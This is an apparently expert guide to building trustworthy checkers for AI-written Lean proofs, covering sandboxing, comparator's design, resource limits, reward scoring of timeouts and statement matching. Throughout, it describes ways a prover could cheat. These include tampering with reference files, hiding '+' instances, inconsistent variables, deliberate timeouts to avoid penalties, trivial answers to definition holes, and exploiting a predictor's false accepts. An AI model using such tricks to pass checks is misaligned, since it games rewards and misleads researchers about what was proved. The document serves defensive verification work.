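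Code in a container can't normally reach files or credentials the operator has left outside it. But the container doesn't separate the processes inside it from one another. If the judge and the reference file share a container with the candidate, the candidate's code may be able to tamper with both. Docker also allows network access unless the operator turns it off. Starting a new container for each proof means loading Mathlib again, whereas reusing one allows the same contamination as a warm pool. And since containers share the host's Linux kernel, a kernel flaw can let code escape.

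Landlock is a Linux security feature that lets a program without administrator rights restrict itself and every program it starts. The command-line tool landrun starts a command under Landlock rules. By default, landrun denies the command access to all files and the network, and passes it no environment variables. The operator lists what the command may read, write or execute. In Voss's thread, the Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich pointed out that Mathlib's automated builds already use landrun.

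Landlock can block more in newer versions of Linux. It needs version 6.7 or later to restrict the network, and at first it could restrict only TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page for version 7.1 lists no rights for UDP, which programs use for domain-name lookups, among other things. The documentation for version 7.2 includes them.

Unix sockets, which let programs on the same machine communicate, were another gap. Sandboxed code could use one to get a program outside the sandbox to act for it. Comparator's page on Reservoir therefore tells users to start comparator through another Linux tool, `systemd-run`, with an option that blocks these sockets. According to the page, Linux 7.1 should fix the problem.

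A program that judges untrusted proofs should refuse to run if the system doesn't support the Landlock restrictions it needs. The Linux documentation advises programs to take a "best-effort" approach, applying whatever restrictions the user's version of Linux supports, but that advice suits applications meant to give users some protection on any machine. If landrun runs in best-effort mode on a system without Landlock, it starts the command with no sandbox and gives no warning.

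Landlock sets no limits on time or memory, so a candidate can still exhaust the machine's resources. The landrun requirement also makes installation harder. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, called it "quite onerous" because nothing else in the Lean ecosystem needed Linux specifically or the programming language Go.

### How comparator keeps the verdict out of reach

Comparator combines sandboxes with a separate process for the decision. When Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, asked how it worked, Böving said that it trusts the reference file and assumes the candidate may be "arbitrarily evil". The version that uses landrun works as follows:

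1. It compiles the reference file in a sandbox. The sandboxed process can read the whole file system but can write only to `/dev` and to the project's `.lake` directory, where Lean's build tool, Lake, puts compiled files.
2. In another sandbox, which can write only to `/dev`, a program called lean4export converts the compiled reference file to text.
3. It compiles and exports the candidate in the same way.
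4. Outside the sandboxes, comparator's own process reads both texts, compares the statements, checks the axioms and replays the candidate's declarations through the kernel.

Comparator has an export step because olean files are dangerous to open. Lean maps them directly into memory and follows their pointers without checking where they lead, so a carefully corrupted file could take over the program that loads it. In comparator, that program is lean4export, which runs in a separate process from the judge. Böving explained that an attacker who took over lean4export could only send input to the judge. If the two shared a process, the attacker might make the judge print "accept". A compromised compiler or exporter can still supply false declarations, but the judge checks them like any others.

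The kernel runs in the same process as the judge. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, this is safe because the worst an attacker can do by that stage is exploit a fault that makes the kernel accept a false proof, and the same fault would work if the kernel ran elsewhere.

The Lean Language Reference lists six actual or possible soundness bugs as fixed in Lean 4.33.0, in the summer of 2026. Four of them did not affect comparator's users, which gives a rough idea of the benefit.

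#### What the operator still has to arrange

Comparator exports the reference file before it compiles the candidate, so the candidate's code runs too late to change the version the judge reads. But that code can write to `.lake`, where Lean projects usually also keep downloaded libraries, and a change there could affect later runs. lean-eval, a benchmark that scores proofs with comparator, now shares one copy of its libraries between submissions and makes it read-only inside the sandbox, according to Lean's instructions.

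Code in the sandbox can also read the whole file system. Blocking the network makes it harder for the code to send out what it finds, but the candidate could still copy a secret into its error messages or compiled output. The safest course is to keep credentials and other people's submissions off the machine.

Comparator's guarantee holds only if nobody has already compiled the candidate, or any other hostile file, outside the sandbox on the same machine. Boris Alexeev, who had used AI on many of the open problems posed by Paul Erdős, told Rute that this didn't fit his work, because he often spent a long time compiling parts of a solution before it was finished. Böving confirmed that the rule guards against code that rewrites files such as the reference file. Rute proposed keeping the reference file somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and combining it with the solution on a fresh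 machine. Another participant suggested deleting `.lake`, but that would not restore a reference file whose source had changed.

Rute also thought, in December 2025, that such attacks were beyond current AI. Hulin has since found a kernel fault with an AI model's help, which makes that assessment less reassuring.

An operator who doesn't trust the sandbox can compile the candidate on a separate, disposable machine and copy over the finished `.lake` directory. Comparator then doesn't need to compile the candidate again, and the judge still reads the exporter's output rather than the copied files.

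All this, including a recheck of Mathlib, took 20 seconds on one processor core when Böving timed it on an Erdős problem in October 2025. He considered that acceptable for a final judge but not for training. At that speed, 8,192 candidates would need about 45 hours of processor time. Jannis Limperg, one of AXLE's developers, explained in Rute's thread that the expensive graphics processors used in training sit idle while Lean checks each batch. A preloaded worker with its own sandbox is more realistic for training, with comparator kept for results that matter.

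Lean's developers have since made comparator part of Lean, as the command `lake comparator`, and replaced landrun with bubblewrap. Bubblewrap uses namespaces, the Linux feature behind containers, to give a process a private view of the system. According to Lean's instructions for lean-eval, users no longer need to build the exporter separately, which removes a common source of version mismatches. Users still need Linux, and on Ubuntu 24.04 they may need administrator rights to install bubblewrap.

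### Testing the sandbox

A sandbox that has silently failed looks the same as a working one when it runs ordinary proofs, so the operator has to test it with files that try to break the rules. The GitHub organization leanprover, which publishes Lean's code, described four such tests in its May 2026 security notes for the lean-eval benchmark, which still used landrun at the time.

| Test | What happens in the test | Passing result |
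|---|---|---|
| Writing files | A test file tries to write to the temporary directory, the home directory, the parent directory, a location outside reached through a link in `.lake`, and `.lake` itself | Only the write inside `.lake` succeeds |
| Reading variables | The operator puts decoy secrets in the environment variables, and a test file reports which variables it can see | It sees only variables on a short list of permitted ones |
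| Running the build tool | The operator runs `lake env`, which sets up Lean's environment outside the sandbox, on a project whose code would print a marker | No marker appears |
| Starting programs | A test file tries to start a shell and several other programs | Only `lean` starts |

lean-eval runs the tests for files and variables before it evaluates each submission. The test for variables uses a list of permitted names because a search for known secrets would miss a new kind of token. Maintainers run the other two tests by hand after relevant updates.

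The test for starting programs was added because a candidate might leave a background program running after compilation, which could then replace the compiled file before the exporter read it. On 4 May 2026, leanprover found that landrun blocked every program this attack would need to start. Comparator also limits what an attacker could gain, because the replacement file would still have to pass the statement comparison, the axiom check and the replay.

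None of the four tests checks network access. An operator should add a file that tries to open a TCP connection, send a UDP message and connect to a Unix socket outside the sandbox. All three attempts should fail. The operator should set up targets that are known to respond, since a connection to a dead address fails with or without a sandbox.

A warm pool also needs a test for contamination. One request can leave harmless markers in memory and on disk, and a later request to the same worker can check for them. Crashing a worker on purpose will show whether other requests lose their results. It also helps to run the same proofs in several orders and compare the verdicts with those from fresh processes, since a verdict that depends on the order points to contamination.

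Passing results apply only to the versions that the operator tested. lean-eval therefore pins its external tools to exact versions, and an automatic check rejects changes that would let a tool update itself unnoticed. Its maintainers also warn that a test can miss a fault if comparator's real settings drift from those in the test project. The change from landrun to bubblewrap calls for new tests, because the May 2026 results are for a sandbox that lean-eval no longer uses.

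## Setting time and memory limits

A sandbox restricts what a candidate proof can access, but a tactic in the proof can still loop and occupy a worker until something stops it. A tactic that keeps allocating memory can also crash every other check on the machine. Pipelines therefore limit how long each check may run and how much memory it may use. Some valid proofs exceed these limits and are wrongly rejected.

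### Limits inside Lean and outside it

Lean has two limits of its own. The first limits work, measured in heartbeats of a thousand small memory allocations each. By default, Lean stops a command after 200,000 heartbeats. The count doesn't depend on how fast or busy the machine is, so a given proof normally stops at the same point every time, and Lean's error message calls this a "deterministic" timeout. The second limits recursion depth, which is how many nested calls Lean's procedures may make. With this limit, runaway recursion causes an ordinary error before it can overflow the stack (the memory that holds unfinished calls) and crash the process.

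A submission can change both limits in its own text. The line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0` removes the heartbeat limit, and legitimate proofs use it too. When Xu built the miniF2F solutions from Ren and colleagues' model, one proof failed at the default 200,000 heartbeats because he had disabled that line while browsing the file. A pipeline that banned the option would reject such proofs and still lack a reliable time limit, because code that sleeps or waits for another program uses hardly any heartbeats.

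| Limit | Who enforces it | Can the submission change it? | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | Lean | Yes | Lean reports an error and carries on |
| Recursion depth | Lean | Yes | Lean reports an error and carries on |
| Wall-clock time (real elapsed time) | A supervising process outside the sandbox | No | The supervisor kills the check |
| Memory | The operating system | No | The operating system kills the check |

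The two outer limits work only if the candidate cannot change them, so their values should come from the pipeline's own settings, never from the submission or from a file that its code can write. In AXLE, for example, the training pipeline chooses the time limit for each request, up to a service-wide cap. The supervisor also has to stop any programs that the candidate started. Linux control groups (cgroups) help by putting a process and all its descendants under one memory cap and letting the supervisor kill them together.

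Heartbeats are still useful as an inner limit. They give reproducible results, and when an attempt reaches the limit, the Lean process keeps running with Mathlib loaded, whereas killing a REPL means loading the library again. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of limit in building a benchmark of 68,932 proof attempts, with 800,000 heartbeats for each attempt and 180 seconds for each command.

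### Valid proofs that run out of time or memory

A memory limit can reject a correct proof. One valid DeepSeek proof needed about 17.8 GB of memory, and its check never finished on a laptop with 16 GB. The problem, `mathd_numbertheory_221`, is to show that exactly 11 positive integers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. A person would notice that these are the squares of primes, but the model's proof relied on `rfl`, which made Lean compute the answer.

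In Xu's look-up by name, Lean gave the same "unknown constant" message for this proof as for the invalid `apply?` proof. This theorem was missing because the machine had too little memory, whereas the `apply?` theorem was missing because its proof was faulty. A rerun with more memory showed which cause applied to this proof.

The time and memory a proof needs also depend on the version of Lean and how the pipeline runs the proof. RexWang found that the same problem generally ran quickly and used little memory in tactic mode on Lean 4.19.0. A higher recursion limit recovered only seven of the 73 released solutions that failed on that version. Raising the limit can also make stack overflows more likely, which RexWang listed as another cause of failure.

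Milikic and colleagues provide the best estimate of how often time limits cause false rejects in training. They trained a prover with 8 billion parameters by GRPO. At each step the model made eight attempts at each of 128 theorems, and 64 Lean workers checked the 1,024 candidates with a limit of 60 seconds per proof. In a sample of 24,576 candidates, 870 (3.5%) timed out. The researchers then checked those again with a limit of 600 seconds:

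| Result of the second check | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Valid | 463 |
| Invalid | 334 |
| Still unresolved | 73 |

Of the 797 that finished, 463 (58%) were valid, compared with 64% of the candidates that Lean had finished checking within the original limit. A timeout was therefore very weak evidence that a proof was wrong. The 463 false rejects made up about 3% of all known valid proofs in the sample.

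The prover scored lower when it was trained with a shorter time limit. Before GRPO, it solved 53.8% of miniF2F's problems with one attempt each. After one pass through the training problems, it solved 62.4% when trained with a 60-second limit and 59.8% with a 13-second limit. With 32 attempts per problem, the scores were 71.3% and 69.7%, both below the 72.8% from before training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the gap between the two limits. But a lower score with the shorter limit makes sense, because a short limit withholds reward from slow proofs, and proofs of harder theorems are often slow.

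The shorter limit cut the time to score a batch from 420 seconds to about 90, which reduced the whole training step from 1,050 seconds to 720.

### How many workers to run

A small group of slow candidates can take up most of a pool's time. Suppose a pipeline has to check 4,096 candidates on 64 workers. Of these, 3,840 take one second each, and the other 256 never finish. The pipeline gives each of the 256 two attempts of 60 seconds. If the work divides evenly among the workers, the wall-clock time is:

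- Candidates that finish: 3,840 × 1 s ÷ 64 = 60 s
- Candidates that time out: 256 × 2 × 60 s ÷ 64 = 480 s

About 6% of the candidates time out, and they take up 89% of the 540 seconds. Dropping the second attempt would save 240 seconds. Doubling the number of workers would save 270 seconds if the machine had enough processors, but adding workers could never bring the total below 120 seconds, because a single looping candidate takes that long. The total will exceed 540 seconds if a looping candidate starts near the end, when the other workers are idle.

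In a separate test, Milikic and colleagues found that going from 32 to 64 workers raised throughput by 15%, while going to 96 added less than 1%. They think the slowest checks determined how long a batch took. A shortage of processors would produce a similar pattern, as it did in AXLE's test, so looking at processor use can help identify the cause.

Their training figures suggest that timeouts took up only a small part of the checking time. With a timeout rate of 3.5%, a batch of 1,024 contains about 36 timeouts, which would take 34 of the 420 seconds if spread evenly over 64 workers. Most of the remaining time must have gone to proofs that were slow but finished, or to workers waiting for the last few checks. The pool used an average of 26 seconds of worker time per candidate, so the one second assumed in the worked example would be far too low for this pipeline. Operators need to measure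 the whole distribution of checking times, not just the timeout rate.

Retrying a timed-out proof under the same limit helps only if something temporary, such as a busy machine, caused the timeout. Milikic and colleagues allowed one retry when they compared their pool with the Kimina Lean Server on 10,000 proofs, but they don't mention retries for the training runs. It usually makes more sense to put timed-out proofs in a separate queue with a longer limit, so that the training step doesn't have to wait for them.

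#### Memory for each worker

Some of the most detailed recent memory measurements come from Isabelle, another proof assistant. *Isabelle Pool Server* (Ren and Li, 2026) describes a service that keeps a pool of Isabelle sessions running for training loops and AI agents. Each session needed between 886 MB and 1,263 MB, depending on which library it had loaded, and the service needed 3.7 to 4.2 GB more, so 100 GB can hold the service and between 77 and 111 sessions.

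These figures are for an idle session that has checked one file. Ren and Li also submitted proof steps designed to loop. The server stopped every looping step at its time limit and removed it from the session, but memory use didn't go back down. Rewriting loops left a median of 1.2 GB in use after 30 seconds, and the one that ran for 120 seconds left about 7 GB. The service doesn't replace such a session automatically, so the client has to close it. Anyone running a Lean pool that reuses its processes should watch for the same growth.

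Ren and Li capped each Isabelle process at 9 GB. This cap alone doesn't protect the machine, since a few dozen processes could together use far more memory than it has. The server therefore also decides whether to admit each new session. In one test with 48 GB of memory, it reserved 4 GB for each new session and refused any that would push memory use past 85% of the total. It admitted 27 sessions and refused the 28th, with 37.5 GB in use, and Linux never had to kill a process. Ren and Li estimate that about 35 sessions would have fitted. The unused memory leaves room for sessions to grow, though those already admitted could still outgrow it.

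The numbers don't apply to Lean, so operators should measure peak memory on their own candidates. The machines on which Milikic and colleagues built their benchmark had 1,008 GiB for 64 workers, or just under 16 GiB each if shared equally, which is less than `mathd_numbertheory_221` needs. Giving every worker enough memory for one unusual proof would be wasteful. Operators can instead use a few workers with much more memory to rerun candidates that exceed their cap.

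### Scoring a check that ended without a verdict

If Lean reports an error, including one about heartbeats or recursion depth, the candidate has failed and the reward is 0. If the check ends without a verdict, the score should depend on whether the candidate caused this.

| What happened | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The check reached its time limit | A slow or looping candidate | Score 0, and recheck a sample with a longer limit |
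| The check reached its own memory cap | A candidate that needs a lot of memory | Score 0, or rerun it on a larger worker |
| The whole machine ran out of memory | Possibly a different candidate | Retry |
| The server crashed or the network failed | Usually the infrastructure | Retry, and exclude the candidate if the fault persists |

Scoring a timeout as 0 penalizes some valid proofs. GRPO gives each failure in a group of *G* candidates with *k* successes an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)). If seven of eight candidates succeed and the eighth is a valid proof that times out, its advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, and training pushes the model away from it. This is tolerable on an easy theorem, where the model already has seven faster proofs. A timeout does more harm on a hard theorem if it rejects the group's only valid proof, because all the rewards are then 0 and the model learns nothing from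 that proof.

Excluding every timeout would avoid this but create a loophole. A candidate that fails when others succeed gets a negative advantage, while an excluded candidate has no effect on training. A model that couldn't prove a theorem could then avoid the penalty by writing a proof that loops until it times out.

Milikic and colleagues deducted 0.02 from the reward for a timeout, compared with 0.1 for malformed output. Even a deduction this small can have a large effect under the standard advantage formula, which divides by the group's standard deviation. If one candidate in a group of eight times out and the other seven fail with a reward of exactly 0, the size of the deduction cancels out and the candidate that timed out has an advantage of −√7. Giving timeouts a reward of 0 as well avoids this.

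Infrastructure failures need different treatment because they carry no information about the proof. If a server crash gives half of a group's valid proofs a reward of zero, the update makes the model less likely to generate those proofs and more likely to generate the other valid ones. One crash can affect many groups at once. AXLE automatically retries requests after worker crashes and network errors. If retries keep failing because the service is down, the pipeline should leave the candidate out and compute the group's mean and standard deviation from the rest.

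Retries also need a limit, since a candidate can crash Lean itself, for example by overflowing the stack. A candidate that crashes two fresh processes while others run normally on the same machine should score 0. Otherwise crashing would become another way to avoid a penalty.

The pipeline can apply these rules only if the server reports why a check ended. Ren and Li tested this by killing one of eight Isabelle processes. The other seven sessions kept working, and the eighth client received a message that its prover had died, not that its proof had failed. On Linux, a cgroup also counts its out-of-memory kills, which helps distinguish them from other crashes.

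Outside training, the right way to treat a timeout depends on what the results are for. Milikic and colleagues left timeouts and infrastructure failures (507 of 81,660 attempts) out of their benchmark data because labeling them "invalid" would often have been wrong. But when they measured their prover on miniF2F, they counted a problem as unsolved if every attempt at it timed out. Otherwise a prover could raise its score by timing out on problems it couldn't solve.

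#### Predicting the missing verdicts

Milikic and colleagues also tried replacing slow checks with predictions. While Lean checked a batch of proofs, two language models predicted which ones it would accept. The predictions were ready after about 90 seconds, when Lean had finished checking some 43% of the proofs. The pipeline kept those results, canceled the unfinished checks and used predictions for nearly all the remaining proofs. Trained this way, the prover solved 62.2% of miniF2F's problems with one attempt each, almost the same as with the full 60-second limit, and each training step took 31% less time.

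But the predictions also introduce false accepts. Over all the candidates at a given step, the two models together accepted 17.8% of the invalid proofs at step 25 and 28.9% at step 250. A weaker predictor accepted 99.6% of them by step 250, and the prover trained with it scored 48.4% by the end of the first pass through the problems, worse than before training. The researchers consider this consistent with the prover exploiting the predictor's mistakes. If false accepts are the main concern, a somewhat longer time limit is the safer way to recover slow proofs.

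#### Which rates to log

Timeouts, memory kills, crashes, retries and exclusions should each have their own rate, broken down by theorem and training step, because a single figure for failed proofs would hide them all. Recording how often retries succeed also helps, since frequent success suggests that the service is unreliable. Rechecking a random sample of timeouts with about ten times the time limit gives an estimate of the false-reject rate. Milikic and colleagues rechecked all of their timeouts this way.

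If the timeout rate rises during training, either the model is writing slower proofs or the machines are overloaded. Rerunning a fixed set of test proofs can help to tell which. On the same version of Lean, these proofs should use about the same number of heartbeats each time, so if they start taking longer to run, the machines are probably overloaded.

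## Checking that the proved statement is the one that was set

A prover can stay within every time limit, use only permitted axioms, and still write a valid proof of a different theorem from the one it was set. It can do this without changing the theorem's text, because Lean's elaborator interprets that text using the notation, definitions and settings that come before it. Two files can therefore contain identical theorem text and prove different things.

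For example, each time `+` appears, the elaborator searches for an instance, which is a record of the operation that `+` stands for on the given type. The instance becomes part of the elaborated statement, but Lean normally leaves it out when printing the statement. A file can declare its own instance that gives `+` another meaning on the natural numbers. The two-line example in Rute's thread on a better checker did this, and the printed theorem looked normal because the instance was not shown.

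A `variable` line can add hypotheses to the theorems after it, and if those hypotheses contradict each other, anything follows from them. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) gives inconsistent variables as a simple example of how an AI-written proof can look believable when it isn't. A file can also redefine a term that the statement uses.

Lean reports no error in these cases, so a checker needs a reference file to notice the difference. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the documentation of the AXLE tool that makes this comparison, gives an example in which the reference file states 2 = 2 and the submission proves 1 = 1 under the same name. The submission compiles without errors or warnings, and the tool then prints:

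```
Theorem 'foo' does not match expected signature: expected type 2 = 2, got 1 = 1
```

If the two statements differ only in a hidden instance, a message like this may show the same formula twice, and someone then has to print the full terms to see the difference. According to The Lean Language Reference, some external checkers can print them in a raw form that notation in the source file doesn't affect.

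### Four ways to match statements

| Method | What it misses | Valid proofs it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Search the source text for suspicious words | Any trick whose words are not on the list | Proofs that use a listed word harmlessly |
| Fix everything before the proof and accept only a proof body | Text that ends the proof and starts new commands, unless the pipeline blocks it | Proofs that need their own definitions or separate lemmas |
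| Compare the elaborated types | A changed definition behind an unchanged name | Proofs of statements that Lean elaborated differently |
| Compare the types and every constant they depend on | Mistakes in the reference file | Proofs of statements that Lean elaborated differently |

Searching the source text is the easiest method to set up. Hatfield (2026), in *zero-trust AI benchmark*, described a test on 297 unsolved conjectures. The test bans 19 words, including `sorry` and `native_decide`, treats warnings as errors and checks the axiom list. Banning the words Hatfield gives as examples helps exclude unfinished or untrusted proofs, but it does not detect a changed statement.

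*LeanParanoia*, a checker that works without a reference file, comes closer. By default it rejects files that contain phrases such as `local instance` and `local notation`, but users can permit these because ordinary proofs use them too. Its documentation warns that the tool can't guarantee soundness and recommends also checking critical proofs against a reference file. A word search also misses code that assembles its keywords during compilation, as one coding agent's solution on FormalQualBench did. Rute (2025) called another developer's collection of such checks "pretty ad hoc" because it would let through fake proofs and reject legitimate ones.

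With a fixed header, the pipeline writes the imports, definitions and theorem statement, and the model supplies only what comes after `:=`. Lean therefore fixes the statement's meaning before any of the model's code runs. In Rute's thread on unsolved problems, Elliot Glazer suggested a public version of this, a website with a text box that accepts only a term of type `RiemannHypothesis`. The pipeline must check that the model's text is a single proof, since pasted text could finish the proof and then add other commands. The method suits short proofs better than long ones, which often need new definitions and dozens of lemmas.

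Comparing elaborated types lets the model write a whole file. The comparison detects the altered `+`, because the two types contain different instances, and the added variables, because they appear in the type as extra hypotheses. But a type refers to definitions by name. Suppose the reference file defines "good" numbers and asks for a proof that 100 is good. A submission could define every number as good, which would make the proof trivial. Both types would be `Good 100`, so the checker has to compare the definitions of `Good` as well.

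### What SafeVerify compares

*SafeVerify* takes two olean files, which it calls the target and the submission. The target is the compiled reference file. After replaying both files through the kernel, it goes through the target's declarations one at a time:

1. It looks for a declaration with the same name in the submission.
2. It checks that both are of the same kind, so that a definition can't stand in for a theorem.
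3. It compares their types.
4. If the declaration is a definition, it also compares the bodies, unless the target's version depends on `sorry`.

It also checks the axioms behind the submission's definitions and theorems. If the statement of `one_add_one` had changed, the documented message format would give:

```
Found a problem in submission.olean with declaration one_add_one: theorem type mismatch
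```

An optional setting adds the expected and actual types. A missing theorem gives "declaration not found in submission" instead.

GasStationManager also uses SafeVerify to judge programs that come with proofs of correctness, and some of its rules make more sense for programs than for mathematics. One concerns partial definitions, which are functions that Lean does not require to finish. A function that loops forever can have the required type and still be useless. The documentation is inconsistent about whether SafeVerify bans partial definitions by default. Its list of checks includes a ban on partial and unsafe definitions (unsafe ones are exempt from Lean's usual logical safeguards), but it also describes an option, `--disallow-partial`, that turns on the ban on partial ones. Setting the option is safer for anyone who needs that ban.

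SafeVerify doesn't look for `implemented_by` or `extern`, which make Lean run code other than a function's definition, or for `noncomputable`, which marks a definition that Lean can't run. These are hard to detect in an olean file and matter most when someone intends to run the submitted program. The documentation suggests searching the source for them, which is reasonable because the search supplements the comparison of terms instead of replacing it. SafeVerify also doesn't protect the machine during compilation, so the operator has to produce the olean files in a sandbox.

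The exception for definitions that depend on `sorry` can let a submission change more than the author of the reference file intended. Suppose the file leaves the body of a function *f* as `sorry`, defines a second function *g* in terms of *f*, and states a theorem about *g* to be proved. The author wrote *g* out in full and probably meant it to stay as it is. But *g* depends on *f* and therefore on `sorry`, so SafeVerify lets the submission change its body too. A model could then give *f* a useless definition and redefine *g* to make the theorem easy to prove. The documentation suggests making *f* an input to *g*, so that *g* no longer depends on `sorry`.

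When Rute asked whether anyone could break SafeVerify, Mario Carneiro, who develops an independent Lean checker called Lean4Lean, read the code. He thought it "looks pretty good" but noticed that it doesn't check the contents of imported files, which is a problem if a submission can import a file that its author controls. GasStationManager had built SafeVerify for a website that accepts a single file and compiles it against a fixed copy of Lean, so the problem doesn't arise there.

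### Comparator's matching rule

Comparator reads a configuration file that lists the theorems to check. For each theorem, it takes the type in the reference file and finds every constant the type mentions, then every constant those constants use, and so on until it finds no new ones. Each of these constants must be the same in the submission. The comparison includes imported constants, so a submission can't substitute its own version of a Mathlib definition that the statement depends on.

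Böving explained in Rute's thread on the new verifier that the comparison is syntactic, so the two terms must have the same structure. Comparator does not compute whether differently structured terms are equivalent. The code that checks the axioms, compares the constants and calls the kernel was 176 lines long in October 2025. A large part of the case for such a strict rule is that it keeps the program short, which makes it easier to review.

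At that time the rule had a small gap. Lean's prelude contains the most basic definitions, which files normally load automatically, and the kernel treats some of them specially. A submission could in principle alter a part of the prelude that the reference statement didn't use, then rely on that part in its proof. Böving thought such an attack unlikely and said that running a second kernel would stop it. According to Comparator's current page on Reservoir, the comparison always includes the declarations that the kernel treats specially, even if the statement doesn't use them.

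### Valid proofs that fail to match

Strict comparison sometimes rejects an honest proof. Eric Wieser gave an example in the discussion started by Aniva (2025), *Track checking function in Pantograph*. The theorem to be proved in the reference file, `foo`, states that the set of pairs `(x, y)` of natural numbers with a negative product is empty. The submission repeats this statement exactly but adds a definition of the same set, `bar`, above it.

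Lean generates an auxiliary definition to take apart the pair `(x, y)`, names it after the first declaration that needs it, and reuses it later in the file. The definition is `foo._match_1` in the reference file but `bar._match_1` in the submission, where `bar` needs it first. The two versions of `foo` therefore have different elaborated types, although their text is identical and `bar` doesn't affect the theorem's meaning. Pantograph's checker rejected the submission, and Böving said that SafeVerify and comparator would too.

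Imports can have the same effect. Joseph Myers pointed out in Rute's thread that, with different imports, Lean may find an instance by a different route and produce a different term for the same operation.

#### Comparison up to definitional equality

A more lenient checker can accept a statement that is definitionally equal to the original, meaning that the kernel can show the two to be the same by unfolding definitions and computing. For example, 2 + 2 and 4 are definitionally equal. The kernel already accepts a proof of either statement as a proof of the other, so this doesn't let through easier theorems if the constants involved have the same definitions in both files.

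AXLE compares statements this way by default. Its documentation says the alternative, comparing types at face value, is faster but "may very rarely reject valid proofs". Zhu said in Rute's thread on comparator's users that ByteDance's Seed-Prover team also checked that the final theorem's type was definitionally equal to the original, after confirming that the proof had no errors or `sorry` warnings and used only the three standard axioms.

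Even so, the team had a few false rejects. Some came from adding the line `open Classical` to the header. Some statements contain a hidden procedure for deciding whether a condition holds, and with this line Lean may use a procedure based on the axiom of choice. The two versions of the statement are provably equivalent, but the kernel can't turn one into the other by computation. The team inspected these cases by hand and found no cheating.

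Böving and Wieser disagreed about whether the two types in Wieser's example were definitionally equal. Böving said they were "at best provably equal". Wieser thought they would match after enough unfolding, and Aniva reported that Pantograph could accept the example if it unfolded every definition that did not appear in both files. That result supports Wieser's view, because unfolding a definition is one of the steps that definitional equality permits.

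Böving still advised against it. The obvious Lean function for unfolding these auxiliary definitions relies on information that the kernel has never checked, so a checker that used it would be trusting data that a hostile submission could influence. Aniva's method avoids that function, but Böving expected such clever tricks to cause trouble for a trustworthy checker eventually. He preferred to reject the proof.

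For a final judge he is probably right, because a person can look into a rejected result, while nobody may ever look into an accepted one. In training, though, a false reject denies the model a reward, and nobody has time to inspect each case. AXLE's default seems a better fit there, especially since it relies on the kernel's own reduction and the checker needs no special rules for auxiliary definitions.

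Such mismatches seem uncommon. In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, Patel (2025) ran SafeVerify on proofs by three general-purpose AI agents. Of 371 that compiled without `sorry`, 332 passed. Patel attributed most of the 39 failures to `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code and that SafeVerify rejects, and mentioned that one agent had occasionally added axioms. So fewer than 20 proofs, or about 5% of those that compiled, could have failed because their statements didn't match. But none of these agents was being trained against SafeVerify, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a model would change a statement if doing so earned reward.

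### Keeping the statement in a file of its own

Böving offered a way round Wieser's problem, which is to put the statement in a separate file as a definition that the prover never touches. Carneiro had proposed the same layout in May 2025:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := ...

theorem rh_proof : RiemannHypothesis := ...
```

The trusted file contains the definition, and the submission imports it and proves a theorem of that type. The type is now a single name, so nothing the submission adds can change how Lean elaborates it. Carneiro also disliked reference files that state the theorem with `sorry`, because a proof could cite the unfinished theorem. SafeVerify and comparator guard against that with their axiom checks.

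Rute objected that developers don't usually train models on theorems whose whole statement is one name. Carneiro answered that the model could write the statement out in the usual way. The kernel can then check that the model's theorem also has the type `RiemannHypothesis`. This check compares the two statements up to definitional equality and needs no new code to compare terms.

lean-eval has a layout that can combine this with comparator's strict rule. The model writes its proof in `Submission.lean`. A fixed file, `Solution.lean`, connects that proof to the benchmark's statement in `Challenge.lean`, and Lean's instructions call it a "bridge". If such a bridge restates the theorem and cites the model's version as its proof, the kernel accepts harmless differences between the two. Comparator then only has to match the bridge against the reference file. That last step is still necessary because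 the bridge imports the model's file, and an instance or notation from that file could change what the bridge's own statement means.

### Problems that ask for an answer

Many competition problems ask for a number, a set or a yes or no, together with a proof that it is correct. A reference file usually leaves two blanks for these, a definition for the answer and a theorem about it. Comparator's page on Reservoir gives a simple example:

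```
def large : Nat := sorry

theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

A submission that defines `large` as 38 and proves the theorem passes. The theorem's meaning now depends on what the model wrote, as the exercise intends. In October 2025 comparator still rejected such submissions because the definition of a constant in the statement had changed. It now accepts them if the configuration file lists `large` as a definition hole, a blank that the solver may fill. The name, type and universe levels must match, and the definition may use only permitted axioms.

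A model can answer a problem by restating the question. If the problem is to find all numbers with some property, the model can answer "the set of all numbers with that property" and prove the theorem by `rfl`. Comparator's documentation describes the same trick for a yes-or-no problem. The reference file has a definition hole for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The solver is meant to fill it with `True` or `False`, but fills it with the Riemann hypothesis itself. Every check passes because the theorem is true and the proof is valid. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, of every solution that fills a definition hole.

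AXLE doesn't check the form of an answer either. Its documentation says that mathematicians want a closed form, and that what counts as one may be a philosophical question that Lean cannot settle.

Many problems can be set so that nobody has to judge the answer. Myers noted that if the answer has one standard form, such as a numeral, the author can put it in the reference file used for checking, which the solver doesn't see, and tell the solver to use that form. Syntactic comparison works better here than definitional equality, which might also accept an expression that merely computes to the right numeral. Myers gave problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as a harder case because its answer can be written in many legitimate ways. For such a problem, a person could approve the model's answer, copy it into the reference file, and then run the checker.

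If a problem says "prove or disprove", the checker can accept a proof of either the statement or its negation, so the problem doesn't need a blank. AXLE provides this option. If the statement also has a blank for an answer, AXLE requires a disproof to show that no possible answer works. For a problem that asks for an *x* with some property, this means proving that every *x* lacks it. AXLE can't enforce this for every kind of blank. For example, if a theorem mentions the blank only through another definition, the negated statement keeps the blank as a fixed constant instead of covering every possible answer.

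#### Several linked blanks

Some problems have several blanks that depend on one another, such as a function, a second function that calls it, and a theorem about both. A checker has to determine which definitions the solver may change. SafeVerify infers this from `sorry`, which causes the problem with *g* described above. Comparator requires the author to list each blank by name. A definition that isn't on the list has to match the original, even if it calls one that is.

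When the checker tests whether two types are definitionally equal, it may unfold a definition that the model had to fill in. That definition is `sorry` in the reference file but the model's own in the submission, so the types no longer match. AXLE therefore leaves such definitions folded in both files.

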